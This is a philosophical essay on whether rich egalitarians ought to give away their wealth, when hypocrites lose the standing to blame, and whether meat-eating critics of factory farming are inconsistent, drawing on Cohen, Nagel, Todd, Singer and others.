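In *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't Be So Rich* (2020), the philosophers Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman take a harder line than Cohen. They imagine a party where someone cuts a pie into a hundred very uneven slices. Ninety-eight guests eat theirs immediately, which leaves you with a giant slice and Mary with a tiny one. When she asks you to share, it would be absurd to refuse on the grounds that the overall distribution will stay unfair. Mary isn't hungry, so her claim rests on fairness, not need. Brennan and Freiman also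 compare the rich egalitarian to an employer who justifies discriminating by race on the grounds that her one firm has no real effect on the wider problem. The pie is the closer comparison, since the employer mistreats particular applicants while the egalitarian only keeps what she has.

Brennan and Freiman also argue that the standard defences would excuse citizens from promoting egalitarian institutions. This seems right about the "drop in the ocean" defence, because one vote or one afternoon of campaigning usually changes less than one large donation. An egalitarian who thinks she has a duty to vote for redistribution therefore can't excuse herself from giving on the grounds that her donation would change too little.

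### Leaving it to the state

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that equality is a duty of governments. A government claims the right to rule its citizens, so it must treat them all with equal concern and respect, and he thought this requires it to distribute resources equally. Private people claim no right to rule strangers, so they don't owe them the same equality. If the state fails in its duty, its citizens share responsibility for the failure, so each should try to change its policy, for example by giving time or money to an egalitarian party. But they need not give so much that they are left with only what they would have had in an equal society. Dworkin added that people owe help to the starving, out of compassion.

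Cohen doubted the first step. A government that guaranteed everyone a high minimum income and left the rest to the market would not obviously show contempt for anybody. He also pointed to Dworkin's own story of immigrants on an island who divide its resources equally before deciding whether to create a state. If equality is the fair arrangement for them, its fairness doesn't depend on anyone's claim to rule.

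Many followers of John Rawls offer a more general defense of the rich egalitarian. They hold that principles of justice govern a society's main institutions, and that people may otherwise pursue their own interests within just rules. Pleasants answers with a comparison to race and gender. Hardly anyone now thinks that racial or sexual equality requires a person only to support anti-discrimination laws, because unconscious biases can sustain inequality under good laws. He sees no obvious reason why economic equality should be different.

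One possible reason is that nobody could tell what the duty requires. *The Demands of Equality* (Sypnowich 2023) discusses Andrew Williams's objection that citizens generally urged to make egalitarian choices could not know whether they were complying, and that some would do more than their share while others did less. Sypnowich cites Paula Casal's reply that when a husband shirks housework, the arrangement is unfair to his wife even though outsiders often cannot check. This seems a good answer to the claim that there is no duty, but it doesn't help a rich egalitarian who accepts the duty and wants to know whether to give away a tenth of her salary or half.

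A Marxist version of the defence holds that the basic injustice is the unequal power of rich and poor, which charity doesn't change. Cohen replied that even if unequal power causes unequal incomes, the incomes are also unjust, and a rich egalitarian can do something about those. The Marxist might add that he wants poor people to earn a decent living rather than depend on the goodwill of the rich. Cohen shared that preference but pointed out that poor people don't currently have that option. Their actual choice is between living on charity and living in misery, and few would prefer misery.

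### Nagel on giving voluntarily

The defence that Cohen examined most closely came from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nozick had argued that people who want to help the poor can give to private charity, so the only reason to use taxes is to force the unwilling. Nagel answered that someone can reasonably welcome a tax and still refuse to give the same amount voluntarily. Voluntary giving requires difficult decisions, and he thought it makes "excessive demands on the will", which can be more irksome than losing the money.

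Cohen replied by distinguishing an act's difficulty from its cost. Threading a needle is difficult but costs nothing, while writing a large cheque is easy but costs a lot. Difficulty alone is no reason to refuse to give. Losing the money can't be the rich egalitarian's reason either, because she would lose the same amount if the state took it. The only remaining reason is that making herself give is unpleasant, and she can reduce this to a single decision by signing a standing order at her bank.

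Cohen illustrated this with a soldier whose comrade will die unless the soldier loses his foot. It would be far worse for the soldier to saw the foot off himself than to let someone else do it, because he would have to keep sawing despite the pain. But suppose an electric knife will cut the foot off five minutes after somebody presses a button. He loses the foot either way, and pressing the button himself is little worse than having someone else press it. Cohen thought Nagel had treated giving money like the sawing, when it is more like pressing the button.

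His other argument, which he credits partly to Martin Wilkinson, compares giving with voting. Suppose an Equality Party would tax a rich woman an extra £10,000 a year. In the polling booth she finds a ballot paper and a standing order to give away the same amount. Her vote will take effect only if it decides the election, and the standing order will take effect only if the party loses. In each case she gives up £10,000 a year by her own decision, made at the same moment. If she can bring herself to vote for the party, she can't say that signing the order takes too much willpower.

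Cohen called this point devastating, and it does seem to refute the argument about the will. It may also explain why Nagel's view is attractive. A real vote almost never decides an election, so voting for higher taxes costs a rich person practically nothing, and signing a standing order seems a much greater effort by comparison.

*Paradoxes of Egalitarianism* (Paul 2023) quotes Nagel's review of Cohen's book, in which Nagel admitted that he had no answer. He wrote that he could give away everything he earned above the national average and "it wouldn't kill me". He was not going to, but every egalitarian justification he could think of for keeping the money struck him as a rationalisation.

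### Children, savings and money for the cause

Apart from willpower, the vote and the standing order differ in who pays. If the Equality Party wins, all rich people pay, but if it loses, the egalitarian with the standing order pays alone. Nagel had also mentioned this difference, and Cohen thought it had some substance. When Johnny's father buys him a new bicycle, Molly's father has to explain why he won't buy her one although he could easily afford it, which a poor parent never has to do. Molly may grow up not believing in equality and still have a harder life because of what her father gave away.

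A rich egalitarian's daughter lacks the protection from bad luck that an equal society would give her. Her father might therefore save for her, or even pay for private schooling, to make sure she ends up no worse off than she would be under equality. Cohen allowed that this could justify saving, but not extravagant spending. Sypnowich discusses a similar claim by David Estlund, that people may hold out for higher pay to meet their family obligations. She objects that everyone has people to care for, and that it is unjust if only those who can command high salaries can do it properly.

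Cohen also found some truth in a comic speech by Fulvia Morgana, a millionaire Marxist in David Lodge's novel *Small World*. Over whisky that a maid has brought on a silver tray, she tells a guest that Italian peasants know how to be poor with dignity and she does not. Cohen agreed that people who are used to wealth may feel constantly deprived without it. But that deprivation matters only if equality is about how well people's lives go. If equality is about the resources people have, her expensive habits are her own responsibility.

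If these defences work, giving the money away is admirable but not a duty. The last defence Cohen considered goes further and implies that giving it away would be a mistake, because a rich egalitarian may meet the police commissioner at parties, run for office, and work unpaid for the cause. Cohen found this defence more credible in the United States than in Britain, where he judged that elites had less control over politics, and he thought it would be dogmatic to rule it out everywhere.

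Paul says only this last defence survives Cohen's criticism, but that understates what Cohen granted to parents. Paul is right, though, that influence seldom requires an entire fortune. His example is the financier George Soros, who has promoted egalitarian causes for decades and remains a billionaire. Paul also reports that Soros campaigned to keep the American estate tax while using a trust to pass wealth to his heirs without paying it. If that is accurate, Soros could not excuse it by appealing to the burden on the will or the unfairness of paying alone, since the state was already collecting the tax from other people.

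Friedrich Engels is a better example of wealth in the service of a cause. He was a partner in a Manchester cotton firm and used the money to support Karl Marx. In his *Letter to Eduard Bernstein, February 27, 1883*, he wrote that a man can be a socialist and work on the stock exchange while despising stock-exchange men as a class. He said it would never occur to him to apologise for having been a partner in a manufacturing firm. If he were sure he could make a million on the stock exchange the next day, and so fund the party in Europe and America, he wrote, he would go there promptly.

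This is a reasonable defence of the money Engels gave to Marx and the movement, but not of what he spent on himself. It also ignores how he earned the money. Cohen could see no way to reconcile communism with being tough on one's own workers, and a cotton firm's profits depend partly on what it pays them. Engels might have answered that another partner would have run the firm the same way, so leaving would have cost Marx his income without helping the workers.

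Cohen ended by saying that a rich egalitarian may have good reasons for not giving extravagantly, and that he had not tried to estimate how strong they were overall. Each of the reasons he took seriously justifies keeping only part of a fortune. A parent can justify some savings, and a campaigner can justify a budget for campaigning. Neither reason explains why the amount left to give should so often match the small fraction that most rich egalitarians already give.

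### The debate since Cohen

Philosophers have written a great deal about Cohen's criticism of Rawls and very little about his question to rich egalitarians. In 2023 Pleasants knew of only one substantial discussion, by Brennan and Freiman, and he thought it missed the point. They argue that if egalitarianism is true, all rich people must give away their excess income, including those who reject it, so it is arbitrary to single out the few who accept it. Cohen, however, had asked whether rich egalitarians live up to their own beliefs.

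Pleasants also rejects Brennan and Freiman's comparison between excess wealth and stolen goods. Unlike a high salary, stolen goods belong to someone else in particular, and keeping them is a crime that nearly everyone condemns. He suspects that Brennan and Freiman are not egalitarians, and thinks that outsiders who ask the question tend to be harsh and moralistic. The questioners' motives don't affect whether the answer is embarrassing, but they may affect who is entitled to blame whom, which Cohen discussed elsewhere.

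Pleasants describes several ways a rich egalitarian can respond to Cohen. She can give up her belief in equality, as one of Nagel's colleagues did when he said "I guess I'm not an egalitarian". She can give up her money, plead weakness, or try to justify herself. The easiest response is to ignore Cohen's question, which Pleasants thinks most philosophers have done. To explain this, he borrows Tamar Gendler's term "alief", a gut reaction that persists whatever a person believes, such as the terror of someone on a glass walkway who knows that it is safe. Belief in equality is about whole societies and the future, but the question makes a philosopher picture what her own family would lose. This explanation is plausible, but Pleasants offers it as a conjecture, without direct evidence.

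Other recent work questions the assumption that promoting equality is mainly the state's job. *What Does Egalitarianism Require?* (Schmidtz, 2023), the introduction to a set of essays, describes Kaveh Pourvand's view that nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether governments or voluntary associations do more for equality. Cohen saw personal effort as a complement to state action, but Pourvand thinks personal effort may partly replace it. If he is right, an egalitarian who waits for the government to act may be choosing the less effective method.

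### When the advocates do not live by the doctrine

Some opponents of egalitarianism think Cohen's argument supports their case. A reviewer in the Mises Review wrote that Cohen had reduced egalitarianism to absurdity by showing where it leads, since many egalitarians will draw back once they see how much it covers. Pleasants finds the same thought behind much of the questioning, namely that if even egalitarians will not live by their principle, it must be unrealistic.

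Bryan Caplan uses people's conduct as an argument against utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever produces the most happiness overall. He thinks it requires giving all one's surplus wealth to the needy, which no utilitarian he knows of does. The obvious reply is that utilitarians lack the will to do what they believe is right. In a 2014 post on Econlib, Caplan tried to answer this by considering the most conscientious utilitarian he knew, Bill Dickens. In almost twenty-five years he had never seen Dickens treat anyone badly, and he had often seen him do unpleasant things out of duty. Yet Dickens goes skiing in Colorado, and if he forgot to tip a waiter, he would make it up to the waiter rather than send the money to Oxfam. Caplan inferred that Dickens would give his surplus away if he really thought he owed it, so utilitarianism must seem almost as crazy to Dickens as it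 does to Caplan.

This argument is cleverer than pointing at ordinary hypocrites, but it relies on a doubtful idea of conscience. Thomas Colthurst objected in the comments that Dickens is exemplary by conventional standards, which don't require anyone to give away his surplus. According to a reader on Econlib (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer thinks most people follow convention even against their own morality, because they care more about acceptance than about being good. Tipping is conventional and cheap. A man who has always paid his small debts may still fail to pay an enormous one that nobody expects him to pay, even though he believes he owes it.

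Another reply is that a true standard may be hard to meet. In an exchange on Econlib, one critic of Caplan's argument pointed out that any moral theory can be extremely demanding. It is hard to think of a more demanding rule than one that forbids a father to steal from Bill Gates when he cannot otherwise afford treatment for his dying daughter. The response was that utilitarianism makes extreme demands almost all the time, not only in emergencies. That is a real difference, but how often people face such demands depends on how many others need help and how cheaply they can provide it, and Dickens's skiing trips are not evidence about either.

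The standard may also be easier to meet than Caplan suggests. Colthurst had a colleague who gave away half his income, and Colthurst said he would find that much easier than being as kind as Mr. Rogers, the children's television presenter. Peter Singer, the best-known utilitarian, gives about 20 per cent by Caplan's account but has asked the public for amounts like 1 per cent. Schmidtz observes that asking for 1 per cent may raise the most money, but that this doesn't make it the amount people ought to give. An advocate can have good tactical reasons for asking for little, as long as he doesn't pretend that his theory requires no more.

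Caplan's argument is weaker still against egalitarians who, like the socialist in favour of higher taxes, want only a change in the law. An opponent can use their salaries against them only by first showing that Cohen was right about what justice demands of individuals. If one of the defences succeeds, the rich egalitarian is living by her doctrine.

The remaining suggestion is that a doctrine is probably false if it seems crazy even to decent people who profess it. Such reactions may be some evidence, but people can consult their own reactions without studying anyone's spending. Caplan and Huemer have also argued on Econlib about Thomas Jefferson, who condemned slavery and owned slaves until he died. Even if Jefferson was too self-interested to count as a man of conscience, as Caplan could say, plenty of otherwise scrupulous people owned slaves too. Their conduct is much better evidence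 of what they stood to lose from abolition than of whether slavery was wrong.

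## The ambassador who condemned terrorism: when a critic loses the right to blame

On 1 May 2003 Zvi Shtauber, Israel's ambassador in London, told BBC Radio 4 that "nothing can justify the deliberate targeting of innocent civilians". He said he was sure the Palestinians had some legitimate grievances, and that attacks on Israeli soldiers would be a different matter. *Casting the First Stone* (Cohen, 2006) starts from this statement. Cohen objected that it was out of place coming from the ambassador, not that it was false.

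Someone facing condemnation can deny the act, or admit it and offer a justification or an excuse. Cohen was interested in another answer, which challenges the critic's standing to condemn her without disputing the condemnation itself. He identified two versions of this answer.

Cohen knew one version from childhood as "Look who's talking!" In his example, Shapiro complains that Goldstein didn't come to the club last night, and Goldstein replies that Shapiro missed two evenings last week. Unless Shapiro can point to a relevant difference, he is in no position to complain, whether or not Goldstein should have come. The other version had no traditional name, so Cohen called it "You're involved in it yourself". It applies when the critic bears some responsibility for the act he condemns, because he ordered it, asked for it, supplied the weapons or left the other person no reasonable alternative.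 He need not have done anything similar himself. Even if a Nazi subordinate should have refused an order and accepted death, the officer who gave it cannot condemn him for obeying, though everyone else can.

A critic of Israel could make both replies to the ambassador, saying that Israeli forces had killed civilians too and that Israel had left the Palestinians no other effective way to pursue their grievances. A defender of Israel could answer that soldiers who foresee civilian deaths don't necessarily aim to cause them, and that the attackers did have an alternative. A critic could also make the same replies to a Palestinian leader who has approved attacks on civilians and then condemns Israeli bombing. Even where these replies succeed, they don't make it permissible to attack civilians.

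Cohen's paper was itself a condemnation, and *Casting the first stone* (2023), a reply that borrows its title, applies his method to him. It argues that his criticism of Israel was ungrounded and came from anger, so he had no standing to make it and Israel was justified in disregarding it. This argument relies on the principle that people may ignore condemnation that does not come from a genuine commitment to the values it appeals to. The principle is plausible, but anger is poor evidence that Cohen lacked that commitment, because people often get angry about things they care about. If his criticism was ungrounded, it would have been just as bad coming from anyone else. And by Cohen's own reasoning, he could have lacked standing and still been right about the ambassador.

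### Why hypocrites lose standing

Philosophers who accept that hypocrites lose the right to blame disagree about why. Jeff and Kate, for example, are students who both cheated on the law-school admission test. Suppose that Jeff blames Kate, makes excuses for himself and feels no remorse.

In R. Jay Wallace's 2010 explanation, someone who blames others and resents their fault commits himself to looking for the same fault in himself and correcting his own conduct. Jeff has not done this, and Wallace thinks Jeff therefore wrongs Kate. Everyone has an interest in avoiding disapproval. Jeff acts as if Kate lost her protection from it by cheating but he kept his, so he gives his own interests more weight than hers.

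Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, raises two problems for Wallace. First, Jeff may keep his indignation to himself, in which case Kate suffers no disapproval. People can even hypocritically blame someone who doesn't exist. A man who would happily shoplift is not entitled to get angry at a shoplifter in a film, yet he owes the character nothing. Second, the commitment to self-scrutiny cannot be a duty to examine oneself every time one blames someone. If a friend promises to collect you from the airport and doesn't turn up, you may blame him without first reviewing your own record of keeping promises. But if the duty is only a general one, Jeff may have fulfilled it at other times, and Wallace cannot explain what is wrong with his blaming Kate now. Wallace might reply that the duty binds only people who have something to find. But then Jeff seems to be disqualified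 by the faults he would have found, rather than by his failure to look for them.

Fritz and Miller also appeal to equality, but their explanation doesn't require Kate to suffer anything. They think that Jeff, in being ready to blame others but not himself, implicitly denies that moral rules apply equally to everyone, and therefore that people are moral equals. On their view, people have the right to blame one another because they are equals. Jeff forfeits this right by rejecting its basis, like a son who disowns his family and returns years later to demand his inheritance. The comparison is imperfect, because the son ended a relationship, while Jeff remains Kate's equal whatever he thinks. Fritz and Miller grant that Jeff would keep some rights despite this rejection, including the right to respect as a moral agent. They say he would not keep the right to blame, but they don't explain why.

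Todd thinks their argument proves too much, because someone who never cheats, but who blames Kate while letting off a friend for no good reason, also treats equals unequally. Fritz and Miller accept that he loses the right to blame Kate. In Todd's counterexample, terrorists who have just attacked Paris argue that, because Westerners were hardly bothered by a similar attack in Turkey ten months earlier, they have no right to blame anyone for this one. Todd thinks Westerners could admit to the prejudice and still condemn the murders, but could not give the same answer if they had to admit to being terrorists themselves. He thinks Fritz and Miller confuse lacking a right with using it unfairly. This seems correct, because Kate's natural complaint against the inconsistent blamer is that he should have blamed his friend too, which assumes that he has the right. *Why the Moral Equality Account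 of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the appeal to equality against three challenges.

Todd holds that a person has standing to blame if and only if he is committed to the value the act violates. He must at least endorse the value and have some motivation to act on it. Jeff's cheating matters only as evidence that he doesn't care about honesty. Todd supports this with the example of a shopkeeper who is enraged at a shoplifter. The shopkeeper has never stolen anything, but only because his car broke down whenever he set off to rob another shop. Todd thinks he has no more right to his rage than a successful thief would, because the two differ only in luck, which cannot affect moral standing.

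All three accounts deny Jeff the right to blame Kate, but they come apart when the details change.

| Who blames Kate | Wallace | Fritz and Miller | Todd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff, who cheated and excuses himself | No standing | No standing | No standing |
| Jeff, if he blames himself equally but keeps cheating | Doubtful, since his conduct is still out of line | Has standing | Has standing if he has some motivation to stop |
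| Someone who would have cheated and excused himself, but never got the chance | Unclear, since Wallace discusses people who did the same thing | No standing, though not strictly a hypocrite | No standing |
| Someone who never cheats but spares a guilty friend | Has standing | No standing | Has standing |

The case of the would-be cheat shows that Todd's criticism of Fritz and Miller is partly about a definition. They reserve the word "hypocrite" for people who have broken the rule, and Todd objects that this makes standing depend on luck. But their argument from equality relies only on the uneven disposition to blame, which the would-be cheat shares, so by that argument he loses his standing too.

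One problem with Todd's account is that the minimum commitment he states is very low. Nearly every government claims to protect civilians and makes some effort to do so. If some motivation is enough, hardly any government lacks the standing to condemn another for killing civilians. If more is necessary, standing is probably a matter of degree. Todd also admits he cannot explain why a lack of commitment removes standing, and suggests that this may be a basic moral fact.

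### Whether involvement is a separate defect

Cohen thought that involvement in an act could disqualify a critic even if the critic's part in it was not wrong. That would disqualify a great many critics of systems, because they are nearly always involved in what they criticise. Todd argues that involvement matters only when it reveals a lack of commitment, which would make Cohen's two replies the same charge.

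He compares two commanders in a Nazi death camp. Steffen, a typical commander, orders a soldier called Thomas to check the fence and sound the alarm if he sees prisoners escaping. Thomas sounds it, and the guards catch and execute the prisoners. Jonas gives the same order with the same result, but he secretly opposes the regime and stays in his post to sabotage it. He had to send someone, and he picked Thomas because he thought Thomas was the most likely to take pity on the prisoners and report nothing. The commanders are equally responsible for what Thomas did, but it would be absurd for Steffen to blame him, while Jonas can reasonably say that Thomas should have disobeyed.

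Matt King defends Cohen with a more everyday case. Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to dinner next door to a wonderful ice cream shop, then scolds him for ordering a scoop. King thinks that Charlie may have done nothing wrong in choosing the restaurant, but that his part in the lapse still makes it unfair for him to scold. Todd replies that Linus is really accusing Charlie of not caring about the diet. This is convincing if Charlie was thoughtless, but less so if, as King allows, he did care and honestly expected Linus to resist. Even then, Linus might reasonably resent a scolding that leaves out Charlie's own contribution, though he would have less to resent if Charlie said that they had both been foolish.

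If Todd is right, showing that Israel helped to cause the attacks is not enough to make the case against the ambassador. A critic would also have to show that the ambassador, or the government he spoke for, was not committed to protecting civilians.

### Bell's challenge

Macalester Bell argued in 2013 that a hypocrite can still have the standing to blame. We don't usually think that critics lose their right to speak by being mean, petty or arrogant, and Bell saw no reason to treat hypocrisy differently. She added that blame can teach and motivate people even when it comes from someone morally corrupt. If Jeff's reproach makes Kate realise what she did to honest candidates, it has done some good.

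Fritz and Miller answer that an arrogant man need not exempt himself from the rule Kate broke. He may look down on her precisely because he finds it easy to follow. As for the good that blame can do, they think Bell confuses the value of blaming with the right to blame, since people can produce good results by doing what they have no right to do. But they also hold that standing is only one consideration among several, and that blame from someone without it may be appropriate when silence would have dire consequences. If only a reproach from Jeff could stop Kate from cheating her way through law school, Bell could agree with them that he should speak up. They would still disagree about whether Kate had a legitimate complaint against him for doing so.

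Bell also worried that conditions on standing would silence almost everybody, because nearly everyone has lied or cheated. This is a good objection to a rule that only people with clean records may blame, but none of the three accounts includes such a rule.

A more radical sceptic might say that Jeff does nothing wrong in blaming Kate, and that his only fault is failing to blame himself. In reply, Todd imagines a colleague who never answers emails on time and never criticises himself for it. His complacency is already annoying, but it becomes more annoying when he scolds you for a late reply, so Todd concludes that the scolding must be objectionable too. This isn't quite conclusive, because the scolding may add to the annoyance only by drawing attention to his complacency.

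Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, describe the loss in more social terms. They think hypocrites undermine their own claim to moral authority, a status people have within a particular moral community. Bell could accept much of this, because someone who has lost authority can still say something true and useful.

Yaure (2025), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, argues that challenges to a critic's standing are useful because they teach people about the wrong itself. They help people judge whether the blame is accurate, meaning that the act was wrong and the accused was responsible, and whether it is proportionate to the harm. Suppose a mother scolds her son for taking a year off from university to travel, although she did the same at his age. His reply that she did it too fairly raises the question of whether taking the year off is wrong at all.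 People can often find out what a critic has done more easily than they can settle whether an act was wrong, so the critic's record can serve as indirect evidence. If everyone already agrees that the blame is accurate and proportionate, Yaure thinks a challenge to the critic's standing has nothing left to teach. For example, a passenger who is himself a careless driver can still tell the driver to slow down before they hit the barrier.

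This fits political criticism well, because people usually disagree about whether the system is unjust. It is less convincing where the wrong is obvious. Yaure discusses a man who habitually berates waiters without remorse and then blames a friend for doing it once. On Yaure's analysis, his blame is disproportionate because he treats his friend's single outburst as worse than his own habit. But the outburst may deserve exactly that much anger. The man's mistake is about his own behaviour, and if his friend points this out, neither of them learns anything new about the outburst.

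### Blaming people, criticising practices and proposing rules

Most of this debate concerns one person who reproaches another, but critics of a system do other things too. A magazine editor who uses unpaid interns might reproach a rival editor for exploiting his. She might also write that unpaid internships are unjust because only young people with well-off parents can take them, or campaign for a law that makes every magazine pay its interns.

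She needs standing to reproach her rival, and on all three accounts she lacks it if she excuses herself for no good reason. But suppose she would go bankrupt if she paid her interns while her competitors didn't pay theirs. Her rival is probably in the same position, so her excuse covers him as well. He may then not deserve the reproach, whether it comes from her or from an editor who pays all her interns. Critics of systems often run into this problem, because the pressures that excuse them usually affect everyone else in the system too.

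Criticising the practice requires less than blaming her rival. Fritz and Miller define blame as a belief that someone acted wrongly, combined with a negative attitude towards that person, such as resentment. To call unpaid internships unjust, the editor needs only a belief about internships. Someone who had never employed an intern could make the same claim on the same evidence, so her lack of standing to blame her rival doesn't weaken it. Readers may still ask how serious she thinks the injustice is, given that she uses unpaid interns herself. Her wording also matters, because if she calls editors who use unpaid interns exploiters, she is blaming a group that includes her.

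The ambassador's sentence shows how blame and general criticism can overlap. Read literally, it states a principle that applies to Israel as much as to anyone else. Cohen reasonably treated it as a condemnation, since an ambassador who says this about Palestinian attacks is accusing someone. Listeners who think he was in no position to accuse can still accept the principle and apply it to both sides.

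A critic who avoids blaming anybody can still be a hypocrite. In *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy*, Rossi describes a lecherous priest who counsels teenagers against premarital sex. He is compassionate and never condemns them, but he presents himself as committed to a standard he doesn't keep. The editor would resemble him if she let her readers believe she paid her interns.

Campaigning for the law is easier to defend, because it would require her to pay her own interns too. She can even blame politicians who block the bill, because she has not obstructed the reform herself. On Todd's account, her campaign is also evidence of the commitment that standing requires, particularly if the law would cost her a lot.

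This defence depends on whether the law would bind her. Rossi discusses Ted Haggard, an American evangelical preacher who publicly supported a ban on same-sex marriage on the grounds that homosexuality is immoral, while secretly having sex with a male escort. The ban would not have restricted his own secret conduct. The editor would be in a similar position if the law exempted existing magazines. Her defence would also be weaker if her magazine could easily afford the wages while her rivals would have to close, since she would hardly share the sacrifice she was asking for. And if she went on using unpaid interns after the law took effect, she could no longer say she was waiting for everyone else.

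### Getting the right back

Fritz and Miller think a hypocrite regains his standing to blame others once he becomes as ready to blame himself as he is to blame them. He doesn't have to remember what he did. They imagine a woman who once made a rude remark to a colleague, excused herself for it and forgot about it. She has since become considerate and would reproach herself if she remembered, so she may blame other people for being rude.

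Todd considers a harder case. At 25, Paul left his wife and newborn child to travel the world and find himself, and they suffered terribly. At 45, he is back with them, a devoted husband and father, when he hears that another 25-year-old has just done the same thing. Todd thinks Paul may blame the young man, but not with the indignation of someone who cannot understand how anyone could do this. Paul can say that he was equally selfish at that age and that he recognises the excuses. This seems right, and the young man may find Paul's criticism harder to dismiss than a lecture from someone who was never tempted.

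Paul's reputation may take longer to recover than his right to blame. Todd compares him to a film critic who praises a terrible film and cannot restore her readers' trust just by admitting the mistake. Someone who recently thought it was fine to leave his family has given people reason to doubt his moral judgement, and they need time to see that it has improved. Todd adds that a reformed person should sometimes keep quiet even though he has the right to speak, because others may not know he has changed and may take offence.

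Paul has stopped doing what he condemns, but many critics of a system have not. Fritz and Miller would allow some of them to blame others, since they defend a woman who keeps lying out of weakness, feels awful every time and blames other liars. In Yaure's example of an admission, a getaway driver whose partner has shot a bank teller says that the shooting was unnecessary, but also that she should have handled the robbery herself and let her partner drive. Her partner can hardly reply that she is equally involved, because she has already said so. However, the driver is admitting to something she did in the past, while the editor who admits to using unpaid interns will have more of them next month.

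On Rossi's account, private remorse would not have cleared Haggard of hypocrisy, just as it did not clear Rossi's guilt-ridden preacher, because the test is whether a person is willing to accept blame from others. A public admission can invite criticism in a way that private guilt cannot. The editor passes the test if she says in print that she doesn't pay her interns and listens when they complain, but she fails it if she takes offence when an intern repeats her admission to her.

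Even an honest admission doesn't entitle her to tell her rival to start paying his interns tomorrow, because he can ask why she won't do the same, and her admission doesn't answer that question.

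## The opponent of meat-eating who eats meat

The magazine editor could say that she would go bankrupt if she paid her interns while her rivals paid nothing. Someone who condemns meat-eating but eats meat will struggle to find an excuse that good. Most people in rich countries could eat lentils tonight instead of chicken, at little expense, without waiting for a new law or for anybody to join them. People who want to embarrass a critic of some other system therefore like to compare him to a man who denounces slaughterhouses while eating a steak. The comparison is fair only if the critic could leave his system about as easily as the man could order a different meal.

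An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022) accepts that people may buy meat if they can't afford a vegetarian diet or have a medical condition that requires meat, just as someone facing homelessness may deal with a racist estate agent. But it holds that almost everybody else has reasonable alternatives.

Some people also use the comparison to explain their own behaviour. The programmer Jacob Kaplan-Moss, in *This isn't a post about eating meat* (2026), writes that vegetarians are mostly right and that he eats meat anyway, partly because it tastes good. He ends by saying that the whole post is a metaphor for AI. But he is a poor example of inconsistency, because his main objection is to industrial farming and the meat he eats at home comes from neighbours whose farms he can visit. He also declines to judge people who eat differently, and points out that he can afford the freezers to store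 his meat.

### Singer on asking others to boycott

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) called on readers to boycott factory farms, which confine large numbers of animals to produce meat, eggs and milk cheaply. Critics objected that his utilitarianism did not require a vegetarian diet. Singer replied in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980) that he saw the diet only as a means of reducing suffering. The philosopher Cora Diamond had found it curious that a vegetarian like Singer would be happy to eat a lamb that a car had just hit. Singer saw nothing curious about it, because he had never claimed that eating meat was always wrong.

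Singer's case therefore depends on how much people would give up by changing their diet. He weighed the small difference in pleasure between a meal with meat and one without it against a pig's interest in moving about and mixing with other pigs. He admitted that his argument would be weaker if vegetarian food were uniformly awful. Another philosopher had guessed that the recipes at the back of *Animal Liberation* were an essential part of the argument, and Singer agreed.

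Singer also gave reasons why campaigners in particular should not eat meat. Abstaining lets them answer opponents who ask how they can object to killing seals while eating pigs. It also makes it easier for them to take a detached view of the industry, and leaves them less tempted to trade the animals' interests against their own. A boycott gives supporters something to do beyond signing petitions, and Singer thought nobody can "convincingly ask others to do this" without doing it himself. He added that a campaigner could eat meat in secret, but that this hardly seemed worth the hypocrisy and the risk of discovery.

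The remark in brackets matters because people often quote the principle as if it showed that a meat-eater has no right to criticise the industry. Singer's claim is about persuasion, since a secret meat-eater could ask others to boycott meat just as convincingly until somebody caught him. The claim is also only about the request to boycott meat. A campaigner who asks for a law against cages isn't asking anyone to give up something that he keeps for himself. Psychologists have tested whether audiences discount inconsistent advocates, mostly by studying climate advocates.

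Singer's last reason for abstaining was that it shows that a person's belief is deep and sincere. He granted that sophisticated philosophers would understand how someone can sincerely oppose factory farms and still enjoy their products. But he thought most people would react like the Chinese traveller in Oliver Goldsmith's *Citizen of the World*, who watched Londoners boast of their tenderness towards animals while they ate the meat of six different kinds in one fricassee.

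In *Animal Liberation Now*, his update of the book, Singer (2023) goes further and calls it hypocritical to object to people eating dogs while buying pork from pigs confined indoors. He also calls his boycott a "dismal failure" so far. People ate 112 million tons of meat a year when he first proposed it and now eat more than 300 million, mainly because there are more people and fewer of them are poor. He still thinks each person should continue. He argues that a boycott of meat reduces the number of animals that farms raise even if the industry never gives in, whereas a boycott of Air France for carrying laboratory monkeys would have achieved nothing unless the airline gave in, as it eventually did.

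### Whether one purchase changes anything

Critics have disputed that last claim since the 1970s. A supermarket that sells a thousand chickens a week probably won't notice if one customer stops buying them, and the farm certainly won't. Singer conceded in 1980 that he had put the point badly and offered a better argument.

Suppose that a supplier orders another 1,000 animals each time shoppers have bought 1,000. For 999 shoppers in every 1,000, the purchase changes nothing. The remaining one triggers the whole order. A shopper who has no idea how many people have bought meat since the last order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that person, so the expected effect of her purchase is

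(1/1,000 × 1,000) + (999/1,000 × 0) = 1 animal.

This is the same as ordering one animal directly from the farm. The size of the batch makes no difference, because a larger batch lowers her chance of triggering the order but increases the number of animals if she does. In Singer's example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds is worth as much as sparing ten birds for certain. The philosophers Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan later defended versions of the same argument.

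Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, shows that the calculation depends on the shopper's ignorance. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. Richard always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and his neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One sale could therefore trigger 5,000 extra shirts, but a customer who knows Richard's sales record knows that the chance of this is far smaller than 1 in 5,000. Similarly, if our shopper had good reason to think that her chance of triggering the order was one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the expected effect of her purchase would fall to a thousandth of an animal.

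Budolfson thinks meat buyers are in roughly this position. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that passes its date and ends up as dog food, and this surplus absorbs small changes in demand at every stage. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, so they hardly respond to a tiny change in price. He compares the shopper to a voter who knows one candidate is far ahead.

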